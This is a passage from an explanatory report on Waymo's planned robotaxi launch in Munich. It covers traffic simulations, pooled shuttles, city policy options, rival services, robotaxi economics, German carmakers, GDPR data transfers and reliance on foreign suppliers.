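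Price matters too. The researchers assumed that car owners consider the full cost of driving, including the purchase of the car, when deciding how to travel. Many people consider only fuel and parking, so a robotaxi would look more expensive to them. At €0.86 per kilometre, a five-kilometre ride would cost €4.30, about a third of the €13 that Waymo might charge in Munich. At Waymo's likely price, far fewer people would use robotaxis every day, however they travel now.

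Changing the assumptions about sharing and empty driving is enough to reverse the result. The table takes travellers' choices from the simulation without new regulation and applies different assumptions to them. This rough calculation treats all trips as equally long, ignores detours and keeps the number of robotaxi passengers the same.

| Car and robotaxi kilometres per 100 km travelled | Trips within the Mittlerer Ring | Trips outside it |
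|---|---|---|
| No robotaxis | 34 | 72 |
| Pooled, almost no empty driving | 41 | 48 |
| Pooled, 44% empty | 70 | 72 |
| One traveller per robotaxi, 44% empty | 128 | 122 |

With pooling and almost no empty driving, traffic from trips outside the ring road falls by a third. If the share of empty driving matches California's, that saving disappears. Without pooling, traffic rises by about 70% outside the ring road and almost quadruples inside it. Waymo will run far fewer than 25,000 cars in its first years, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show why a favourable simulation of pooled vehicles is a poor guide to the effects of private rides.

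### The centre by day and the outskirts by night

Driverless trips inside the ring add traffic in every version of the calculation because so many passengers switch from public transport. In the simulation, public transport's share of trips within the ring fell from 66% to 26%. About 57% of the driverless service's passengers there had switched from public transport. For trips outside the ring, only 6% had, and almost everyone else had switched from a car.

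Waymo would help the transport system more in outer districts such as Hadern than in Altstadt-Lehel. It would probably help most late at night, when buses are infrequent and the streets have room for more cars. Three kilometres of driving without a passenger could delay a bus full of people in Maxvorstadt at 5 p.m. At 1 a.m. it does not cause a traffic jam, though it may disturb people's sleep.

The timing of demand may help robotaxis support public transport, but its location makes this harder. *Betriebskonzeption und Flottensteuerung von ODM-Angeboten in München*, a study for the city by the consultancy dmo, the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and Moia, forecasts that on-demand rides will peak in the evenings and on weekend nights, because people use them mainly for leisure. Demand is densest in the centre and Maxvorstadt, and a company that depends on fares has good reason to send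 its cars there.

### Pooled driverless shuttles

The University of St. Gallen's *IMO Mobileye Robotaxi Report 2026*, produced with the driving-technology company Mobileye, distinguishes robotaxis from shared "roboshuttles", which can run on demand or follow a timetable like a bus.

The consortium of dmo, TUM and Moia designed its service to complement public transport. Passengers would walk about 230 metres on average to a virtual stop, a pickup point that exists only in the app. The service would refuse trips under one kilometre, so it would not replace short walks. Its price per kilometre would be 50% higher where public transport was good and 50% lower where it was poor.

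For a citywide driverless version, the researchers simulated two fleets over a typical week.

| | Standard fare | Reduced fare |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 300 | 450 |
| Rides per week | 98,508 | 151,402 |
| Bookings that shared part of the ride | 74% | 81% |
| Empty share of distance | 19% | 17% |
| People per kilometre driven, including empty driving | 1.56 | 1.53 |

The reduced fare was €2 plus €0.45 per kilometre before surcharges and discounts. Even then, the service attracted only 0.75% of all trips.

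Waymo's cars in California carry about 1.4 passengers per trip and drive 44% of their distance empty, so they average only about 0.8 passengers per kilometre driven. The pooled fleet would use road space almost twice as well, but that would only match the average private car. It would therefore hardly reduce traffic directly, even if every passenger switched from a car. The consortium also expects little direct relief, but hopes that reliable shuttles would persuade people to live without a car.

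Two earlier Munich services with drivers, MVG's IsarTiger and the private company Clevershuttle, each pooled over 60% of their bookings, so that strangers shared rides. Cost was the main difficulty, and Clevershuttle left Munich in 2020. Even in the densest area the consortium studied, a service with drivers would have taken in about €17 per driver hour at the standard fare, which would barely cover wages. Driverless vehicles could lower the cost, but pooling works less well on the outskirts, where demand is low. The suburban service KNUT pools only 26% of its bookings.

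Neither kind of vehicle seems likely to bring many passengers to the trains. In the city study, only about 15% of on-demand trips connected with scheduled services. In test runs by Dandl and colleagues, less than 1% of travellers used the driverless service to reach a rail station, because Munich's buses already stop nearby and run often. Robotaxis could still support public transport by taking people home after the last bus, which might make them more willing to go out by train.

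The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology spent more than two years studying Moia's human-driven ride-pooling service in Hamburg. Its simulations suggest that pooling can help reduce car traffic, and helps more when driving a private car becomes less attractive (India Education Diary's *Karlsruhe Institute of Technology*). Allianz's *Why Your Next Car Won’t Drive Itself* also presents Hamburg as a model for combining driverless fleets with public transport and says that shared fleets could reduce traffic. Allianz, which is now Waymo's partner, gives no measurements to support this.

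Besides MVG's pooled vans, the MINGA project will test scheduled buses. TUM's *MINGA* lists one automated bus and two bus platoons, in which buses follow each other closely. The Bavarian government also wants to use a planned model region around Munich to study driverless fleets for public transport, according to an answer published by the Bayerischer Landtag. Public money is therefore going mainly to vehicles that people share, though still on a very small scale.

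### What Munich can do

Munich's most direct control is over the kerb. Within federal traffic rules, it can mark pickup bays and ban stopping where a waiting car would block a bus or cycle lane. Waymo can add these bays and bans to its map, and its software should follow them more reliably than a hurried hire-car driver would. A few waiting bays could also reduce how far its cars drive between bookings.

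A charge per kilometre would discourage empty driving most directly. If robotaxis drove the same share of their kilometres empty in Munich as in California, a charge of €1 per kilometre would cost Waymo about €1.80 for each kilometre with a passenger. But no German city charges drivers to enter its centre, and Munich would probably need a new federal or Bavarian law to do so.

The right charge also depends on what the city wants it to achieve. Dandl and colleagues searched for the best combination of road charges, parking fees, public transport frequency and fleet limits. Under their standard definition of social welfare, the best combination was the maximum road charge of €1 per kilometre, with trains and buses running a quarter as often. When they gave more weight to emissions and less to public transport costs, the best combination was 23% more frequent service, almost no road charge,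 and parking fees of €4.84 instead of €2.50.

Munich has more influence over parking fees, but they would mostly affect private cars, because a robotaxi can drop off its passenger and leave. Higher fees could therefore move some drivers onto trains and others into robotaxis, so they would need to come with rules on empty driving.

Those rules could be part of the passenger transport licence. The licensing authority could exempt the operator from the hire-car rules, including the duty to return to base, and in return limit the share of driving done without passengers. Munich would lose much of this influence if the operator were based in Aschheim.

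A limit on fleet size is harder to justify on traffic grounds alone. Dandl and colleagues found no benefit from such a limit, but their finding covers only pooled vehicles. For cars that carry one party at a time, a limit tied to the share of driving done without passengers would make more sense than a fixed number. The operator could add cars once it showed that this share had fallen for its existing fleet.

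Munich could also work with Waymo on tickets. MVG's app could show robotaxis next to trains and buses, and season-ticket holders could get a discount on late rides or rides from poorly served areas. Waymo would have to agree, unless the authority made these arrangements a condition of the licence. A discount everywhere at all times would be a mistake, because it would make switching from the underground to a robotaxi cheaper.

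The city could also pay for pooled shuttles as part of public transport and decide where they run. *Einstieg in Bedarfsverkehre (On-Demand-Mobilität) in der Landeshauptstadt München*, prepared by the city's mobility department (Mobilitätsreferat), proposed financing a first on-demand service from 2025, but it is unclear what came of it. The consortium of dmo, TUM and Moia wanted the city to replace single rides with coordinated pooling and warned against opening the market to the most profitable services without rules. Moia would gain from that policy, but American experience with ride-hailing supports the warning.

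Before the first public ride, the city should at least ask Waymo for the monthly figures it already gives California: trips, passengers, and kilometres driven with and without a passenger. The city could also ask for a short in-app survey on how passengers would otherwise have travelled, which California's data do not cover.

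## What is at stake for German carmakers and rival services

Waymo's first Munich fleet would do almost no direct damage to German carmakers. A hundred cars, each providing 16 rides a day at €13 a ride, would take in about €7.6 million a year, while BMW's annual revenue is well over €100 billion. The bigger risk is that driving software becomes the most valuable part of a car and German firms have to buy it from American, Israeli or Chinese suppliers. German firms would then still build cars but earn less from them. Volkswagen, the German carmaker closest to selling a robotaxi in large numbers, already gets its driving system from the Israeli company Mobileye.

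### The rival services

Every service now carrying passengers in self-driving cars in Germany appears to have a safety driver on board, so none is a robotaxi service yet. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

| Service | Vehicle | Safety driver | Who may ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber and Momenta, Munich | Cars with Momenta's system, model unclear | Yes | Registered Uber customers |
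| Uber and Autobrains, Munich | Not announced | Not announced | Apparently nobody yet |
| MVG (MINGA project), Munich | Volkswagen ID. Buzz | Yes | Nobody in the first stage |
| Moia, Hamburg | Volkswagen ID. Buzz | Yes | More than 1,000 registered residents |
| Hochbahn and Holon, Hamburg | Holon shuttle | Yes | Hochbahn staff from January 2027 |
| Verne, Zagreb | Cars with Pony.ai's system | Unclear | Paying customers |

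Uber has a head start on Waymo in Munich. *Uber, Momenta launch Robotaxi pilot operation in Munich* (Monika, 2026) describes a service area covering much of the north of the city, including the neighbourhoods around the Olympic Park. Registered customers who order an ordinary UberX, Electric or Comfort ride may get a free ride in a self-driving car. Momenta's trial permit covers all of Germany, so the company can test in other cities without applying again. Uber already has customers in Munich, whereas Waymo will probably have to persuade people to install another app. But the trial rides are free and have a person at the wheel, so they reveal little about what passengers would pay or what a driverless service would cost.

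Uber's other Munich project, with Autobrains and the chipmaker Nvidia, is much less advanced. DPA reported that the partners did not name a vehicle, fleet operator or start date when they announced it in June. They don't appear to have named any since.

Moia has carried passengers in Hamburg since 15 July. They had to register in advance and book through Moia's app, according to trend's *VW-Tochter startet Fahrten mit selbstfahrenden Kleinbussen* (2026). The vans drive through Winterhude, Barmbek and Wandsbek, three districts north and east of the centre. Popa (2026) reported in *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg* that the rides were free at launch and that Moia also planned to start in the United States later in 2026 with Uber and the shuttle operator Beep.

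Moia and Hochbahn, Hamburg's public transport company, each run ten vehicles in a joint project called Alike. Radio Hamburg's *Tests zum autonomen Fahren in Hamburg werden ausgeweitet* gives the project's original budget as €52 million, half of it federal money. The project began in October 2023 and was due to end this October, but will now run until the end of June 2027. Hochbahn uses shuttles from the German manufacturer Holon and hopes to let selected members of the public ride after its own staff.

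Hamburg, which for years relied mainly on its own shuttle projects, has also started talking to outside companies. Its transport authority invited eight robotaxi providers to a meeting on 4 November about who may run driverless taxis in the city and on what terms, according to Nahverkehr Hamburg's *Treffen mit Robotaxi-Anbietern*. Munich's notice welcoming Waymo mentions no such terms.

A Berlin start-up already runs cars without safety drivers in Tallinn, Estonia. *Autonomes Fahren im ÖPNV* (Kugoth, 2026) reports that the company fits the Hyundai Ioniq 5 with a roof kit of sensors, cameras and computers, and that on-demand bus pilots are planned for Saxony-Anhalt and Brandenburg. Germany therefore has driverless technology of its own, though the start-up is small compared with Waymo, which has 4,500 cars.

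Verne, the Croatian company behind the Zagreb service, is the only one in the table that charges the public for rides. It showed a two-seat robotaxi of its own design in 2024 but began service using a driving system from the Chinese company Pony.ai. Lyft and the Chinese company Baidu also planned to bring robotaxis to Germany in 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Momenta set for first European robotaxi rollout with Uber in Germany*. They do not appear to have carried passengers there yet.

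### One company's fleet or software for many brands

Waymo chooses a few car models, fits them with its own sensors and computer, and controls the whole system. The Autobrains project's software is instead meant to fit into ordinary production cars from many manufacturers, and DPA gives Audi, BMW, Mercedes and Volkswagen as examples. None of them appears to have announced that it will supply cars for the project.

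Autobrains divides the driving task among specialised AI programs. One assesses who has right of way, another watches pedestrians, and others handle manoeuvres such as changing lanes. An overall system weighs their results and decides what the car does. The company's founder, Igal Raichelgauz, told Müller in *Driverless taxis* that self-driving cars cannot spread widely "if you rely on a single model" for every situation. This argument applies to companies that train one network to do everything, but it applies only weakly to Waymo, which also divides the work among several parts and checks the result.

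The commercial argument is better. A carmaker could install the sensors on its normal production line, which should cost less than converting finished cars. Many brands would share the cost of the software, and a taxi company could buy cars from whichever manufacturer offered the best price. Nvidia supplies a common design for the computer and sensors, DRIVE Hyperion, so that each carmaker does not have to design these from scratch.

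A production car needs more than new software to become a robotaxi. In an ordinary car, the driver is the backup if the power steering or brake electronics fail. A car with nobody at the wheel needs a second way to steer, brake and power its computer. Engineers also have to adapt the software to how each model brakes and turns, and to where its sensors sit. Under German law, the vehicle and its driving system need an operating permit together, so ten models could mean ten sets of tests. Supporting many brands is an advantage only once each brand sells enough cars to pay for that work.

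The difference between the two approaches is also shrinking. Waymo already works with several manufacturers. It uses the Jaguar, the Zeekr-built Ojai and the Hyundai Ioniq 5, and *Waymo und Toyota kündigen Robotaxi-Partnerschaft an* (Herger, 2026) reports that the Toyota bZ4X will join them in Tokyo. The Ioniq 5 carries both Waymo's system and the Berlin start-up's. A carmaker therefore has several possible customers for its vehicles, but those customers can easily switch to another brand.

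#### The BMWs at Waymo's depot

Herger (2026) guesses in *Is Waymo Planning to Use the BMW G61 as a Robotaxi* that BMW might become one of Waymo's suppliers. A video from early October shows more than 30 Jaguars at Waymo's depot in Aschheim, compared with eight in the late September photograph. It also shows at least four BMW 5 Series estate cars with roof boxes and four saloons. Herger suggests that the boxes imitate the shape of Waymo's roof sensors for tests of air resistance at motorway speeds. He also thinks a German car would please the public and be easier to get approved than the Chinese-built Ojai.

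The simpler explanation is that they are staff or support cars. Roof boxes are common in Germany, 5 Series estates are popular company cars, and neither Waymo nor BMW appears to have confirmed a partnership. Herger's point about approval has some merit for the trial permit, because the 5 Series already has ordinary vehicle approval in Europe, but so does the Jaguar. Adapting the Waymo Driver to a new model would also take time that Waymo doesn't have before late 2027. A BMW robotaxi is more plausible as a later replacement for the Jaguar, which is no longer in production.

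### Whether robotaxis pay

No robotaxi company has shown that it can earn back what it spent on the technology. Herger puts the total investment in Waymo since 2009 at $27 billion, based on court documents, press reports and analysts' estimates. This includes $1.1 billion in total for 2009 to 2015, $2.7 billion a year from 2016 to 2020, and $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year since then. If 2026 is counted as a full year, these amounts add up to between $24 billion and $27 billion, so Herger's total is at the top of the range.

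The recent yearly figures may be too low. Alphabet does not report Waymo's profit or loss separately, but combines it with the results of other ventures in a segment called Other Bets. The segment lost about $7.5 billion in 2025, including a $2.1 billion charge for employee pay linked to Waymo's higher valuation. Waymo is by far the largest of these ventures, so it probably accounts for most of the loss. Investors still put $16 billion into Waymo in 2026, which shows that they expect large profits later.

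Waymo is in a hurry to expand because its spending per ride is several times what a passenger pays. It provides 500,000 rides a week, or 26 million a year, so even $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year comes to $58 to $77 per ride. If Waymo provided 20 times as many rides for the same spending, the cost would fall to $3 or $4 per ride. Spending on cars and depots would grow with the service, but much of the spending on software would not. Munich is attractive partly because each additional city helps pay for software that Waymo has largely written already.

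The cost of each car matters less than people often assume. Waymo does not publish the figure, but in 2021 John Krafcik, then its chief executive, compared the price of a fully equipped vehicle to that of a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class, which suggests more than €100,000. The Next Web reports that the sixth generation is designed to be cheaper to build. If a car cost €120,000 and lasted 400,000 km, then at Waymo's American pace of 1,600 km a week and 16 rides a day, it would serve for nearly five years and provide about 28,000 rides. The car would cost about €4.30 per ride, or €2.10 if its price were half as high. That is a useful saving on a €13 fare, but the rest of the fare would still have to cover cleaning, charging, repairs, insurance, remote staff and empty driving.

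Herger's estimates of other companies' investment are $8 billion to $10 billion for Amazon's Zoox, more than $10 billion for Tesla, $2.1 billion for Pony.ai and about $1 billion for WeRide, the last two both Chinese. The figures are not strictly comparable, because some count money spent and others money raised. They still suggest that a company starting later can build a working system for much less than Waymo spent. A carmaker that waited may still have a chance, though it would start without Waymo's driverless experience.

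Momenta sells driver assistance to carmakers and uses the income and experience to develop its driverless system for robotaxis, an approach it calls a "two-leg strategy". In 2025 it said its assistance systems were already in 400,000 cars sold to customers. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both work with Momenta on driver assistance, according to Digital Watch. They are therefore helping to finance a company that could become a competitor or a supplier they depend on.

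### Have German carmakers fallen behind?

BMW says it is staying out of robotaxis to concentrate on private cars, but the analyst Ferdinand Dudenhöffer suspects less flattering motives. Abendzeitung asks in its headline whether BMW has missed the boat, so he presumably suspects that the company could not build a competitive robotaxi. Uber's customers can now ride in cars driven by Momenta's software in the part of Munich where BMW has its headquarters, beside the Olympic Park.

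German firms began working on self-driving cars early but have arguably fallen behind. Mercedes-Benz was testing them in the mid-1980s in a European research programme called Prometheus. Herger argues that the technology was not ready then and that Mercedes lacked the interest to keep going. He says the companies that later became serious contenders came from outside the traditional car industry. According to The Next Web, Germany has had a Level 4 law since 2021, but its companies still run no large commercial fleet without drivers.

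That second point is weaker than it sounds, because no foreign company runs such a fleet in Germany either. The KBA had issued no Level 4 operating permits by late April. Herger also leaves out how hard carmakers tried to develop self-driving cars. Volkswagen put about $2.6 billion in cash and assets, including Audi's self-driving subsidiary in Munich, into Argo AI, an American self-driving company it owned jointly with Ford. Argo closed in 2022. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise and gave up its robotaxi business in 2024. BMW and Mercedes agreed in 2019 to develop automated driving together and suspended the project a year later.

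These failures support the other reading, that German carmakers are sensibly avoiding a business that has not been shown to be profitable. Alphabet could use its search advertising revenue to cover Waymo's losses for more than a decade. BMW could not easily have done the same, because a carmaker's shareholders expect profits and dividends every year. BMW and Mercedes have also been cautious about self-driving functions they had already brought to market, dropping their Level 3 systems this year because of high costs and weak demand.

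Avoiding robotaxis was probably a reasonable business decision in 2020. Whether it still is depends on the private car market, which BMW says it wants to protect. A system that can drive a taxi through Munich could eventually drive a family car there too. Toyota and Waymo said in 2025 that they would explore using Waymo's technology in private vehicles. Herger thinks that supplying robotaxis would make it easier for BMW to put the Waymo Driver in the cars it sells. If buyers start to want cars that drive themselves, BMW will need such a system even if it never enters the robotaxi business.

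A carmaker could buy a self-driving system, as it already buys brakes and chips, but it would risk losing most of the profit to the supplier. If BMW sold a car to a robotaxi company for €60,000 and kept 6% as profit, it would earn €3,600. At €13 a ride, the same car would take in about €364,000 in fares before it wore out. Roeder has suggested that BMW or Audi could supply Waymo's cars. This would give their factories work, but Waymo would keep the fares, the customers and the driving data.

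Robotaxis might reduce car sales less than people fear. At 1,600 km a week, a robotaxi covers about seven times the distance of an average German private car, so it wears out much sooner. The biggest change would be in who buys the cars. A fleet company cares about running costs and repairs, and a passenger on a ten-minute trip has little reason to pay extra for a BMW badge. Premium brands depend on people who want to own and drive their cars, so they would suffer more than makers of cheap, durable vehicles.

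Mercedes-Benz wants to supply a driverless version of the S-Class, its large luxury saloon, to companies that run chauffeur services. It has announced work with Momenta for Abu Dhabi and with Nvidia and Uber elsewhere. The plan suits a brand whose customers already pay to be driven, and it limits how much Mercedes has to invest. But its partners would supply most of the driving software.

Volkswagen has gone furthest. It plans to begin series production of the self-driving ID. Buzz AD in Hanover in 2027, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Diesen autonom fahrenden ID.Buzz will Volkswagen ab 2027 in Hannover bauen* (2026). Moia sells the van together with booking and fleet software, so Volkswagen would earn money from the service as well as the vehicle. Public transport companies can also use the van for shared rides, a market in which Waymo has no product. But Volkswagen still depends on Mobileye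 for the self-driving system, and it is starting with only a few dozen vans with safety drivers. The Hamburg project's €52 million budget, which excludes Volkswagen's own development costs, equals about eleven days of Waymo's spending at $2 billion a year.

On balance, German firms are behind in driving software, and their doubts about robotaxi profits do not justify the lag, since they need the software for other cars too. Waymo's arrival did not cause this gap, and it could help German firms a little by giving the KBA experience with permits that Volkswagen and Mercedes also need. But the harm would outweigh that benefit if Waymo's arrival led German carmakers to settle for supplying bodies and batteries just as their own projects reach production.

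### What the cars record

A robotaxi has to film its surroundings to drive, and its cameras capture faces, number plates and people's front doors. Munich has about 2,300 km of streets, so a hundred cars together driving 8 million km a year would film an average street roughly ten times a day, and more often if they operated in only part of the city. Cars for mapping services such as Google Street View come once every few years.

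Waymo's cars also have cameras inside. The company tells American riders that it uses them to check, for example, whether people are safe, have left something behind or have dirtied the car. It says the cabin microphones are on only while a passenger is talking to support staff. Those rules would be a reasonable starting point for Munich, but passengers there would also have rights under EU law that most Americans lack.

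The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever somebody could reasonably identify a person in a recording. A company needs a legal basis for each purpose for which it uses that recording. For passengers, the ride contract covers the data needed to provide the ride, such as the pickup point. People on the pavement have no contract with Waymo and cannot realistically give consent to every passing car. For them, Waymo would probably rely on "legitimate interests", which requires it to show that the recording is necessary and that the rights of the people filmed do not outweigh the company's interest.

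That is easy to show for images the car uses to avoid hitting someone and then deletes, but harder for footage the company keeps for months to train its software. Waymo can truthfully argue that training makes the cars safer for the same pedestrians, but it still has to keep no more than it needs. Blurring faces would help, but it could make some recordings less useful, because where a person is looking helps predict whether they will step into the road. Keeping only the few seconds around unusual events would be a sensible compromise.

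Because the cars monitor public places on a large scale, Waymo must also assess the privacy risks before it begins, and tell people who is filming them and how to object. A notice on the car with a web address could provide some of this information. But a person who objects may have to tell the company where and when a car passed, which few people will know.

#### Transfers to the United States

Waymo develops its software in the United States, so it has an obvious reason to send recordings there. The GDPR allows this only with safeguards. The simplest route is the Data Privacy Framework, an agreement under which certified American companies may receive data from the EU. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, and the losing side appealed. The EU's highest court struck down both earlier agreements, in 2015 and 2020, because of American surveillance laws. A company that builds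 its whole training process around the framework therefore takes a risk. It could instead use standard contracts approved by the European Commission, but American surveillance laws complicate those too.

Storing the data in Frankfurt would solve only part of the problem. Letting someone in another country view the data can count as a transfer, and some of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines, whose data protection the EU has not recognised as adequate. If an assistant there viewed live images from Leopoldstrasse, Waymo would need additional safeguards. American authorities can also order an American company to hand over data it stores abroad. Running remote assistance from an office in Germany would make it easier to comply with both data protection law and the rules on technical supervisors.

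Waymo does not appear to have said publicly how long it will keep recordings from Munich, where it will store them or whether it will use them for training elsewhere. These questions already apply, before any permits are granted, because its mapping cars have been filming the city since September.

### Chinese technology and dependence on foreign suppliers

The same questions apply to Momenta, which also raises security concerns because Chinese law can require companies to assist the country's intelligence services. A self-driving car has cameras, precise location data and a connection through which its maker can change the software, so critics fear both spying and sabotage. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU restrict high-risk foreign suppliers in critical sectors, including connected and automated vehicles. If it became law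 as proposed, companies using Chinese systems in Europe could have to replace them.

The KBA trial permit that Momenta points to concerns whether a company can test safely, not where its data go. Shuo Xie, who manages Momenta's robotaxi business, said that every kilometre in Munich adds to the system's understanding of the road, according to Monika. The company must therefore learn from what its cars record there. It could do so on servers in Europe and send only the improved software to China, but it does not appear to have said publicly which data leave the EU.

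Waymo also has a Chinese supplier, Zeekr, which would provide the vehicles if Waymo replaced its Jaguars in Munich with the Ojai. Waymo has told American critics that Zeekr has no access to the data, because the vehicles arrive without Zeekr's own data connection and Waymo installs its driving system itself in the United States. This deals with most of the concern about spying, provided independent experts can check it. A Chinese-built van with American software is easier to secure than a car whose driving software comes from China, because the company running the fleet controls the updates.

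A European buyer worried about foreign control has few alternatives. Volkswagen uses Mobileye, the Autobrains project combines Israeli software with an American computer, and the Münchner Taxi-Zentrum would subscribe to Tensor's technology from California. The Berlin start-up and London's Wayve offer European driving software, but both will probably need foreign chips. Requiring European technology throughout would leave Munich with hardly any robotaxis for years.

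Dependence on Waymo would be a minor problem with a fleet of a hundred cars, because passengers could take a taxi or the underground if the company raised its prices, left the city or lost its data connection. That dependence would become serious if robotaxis replaced most of the city's 5,200 taxis and hire cars, because the drivers and their companies could not come back quickly. Munich could guard against this by licensing more than one provider and by making sure its public transport company can change the supplier of its own driverless vans.
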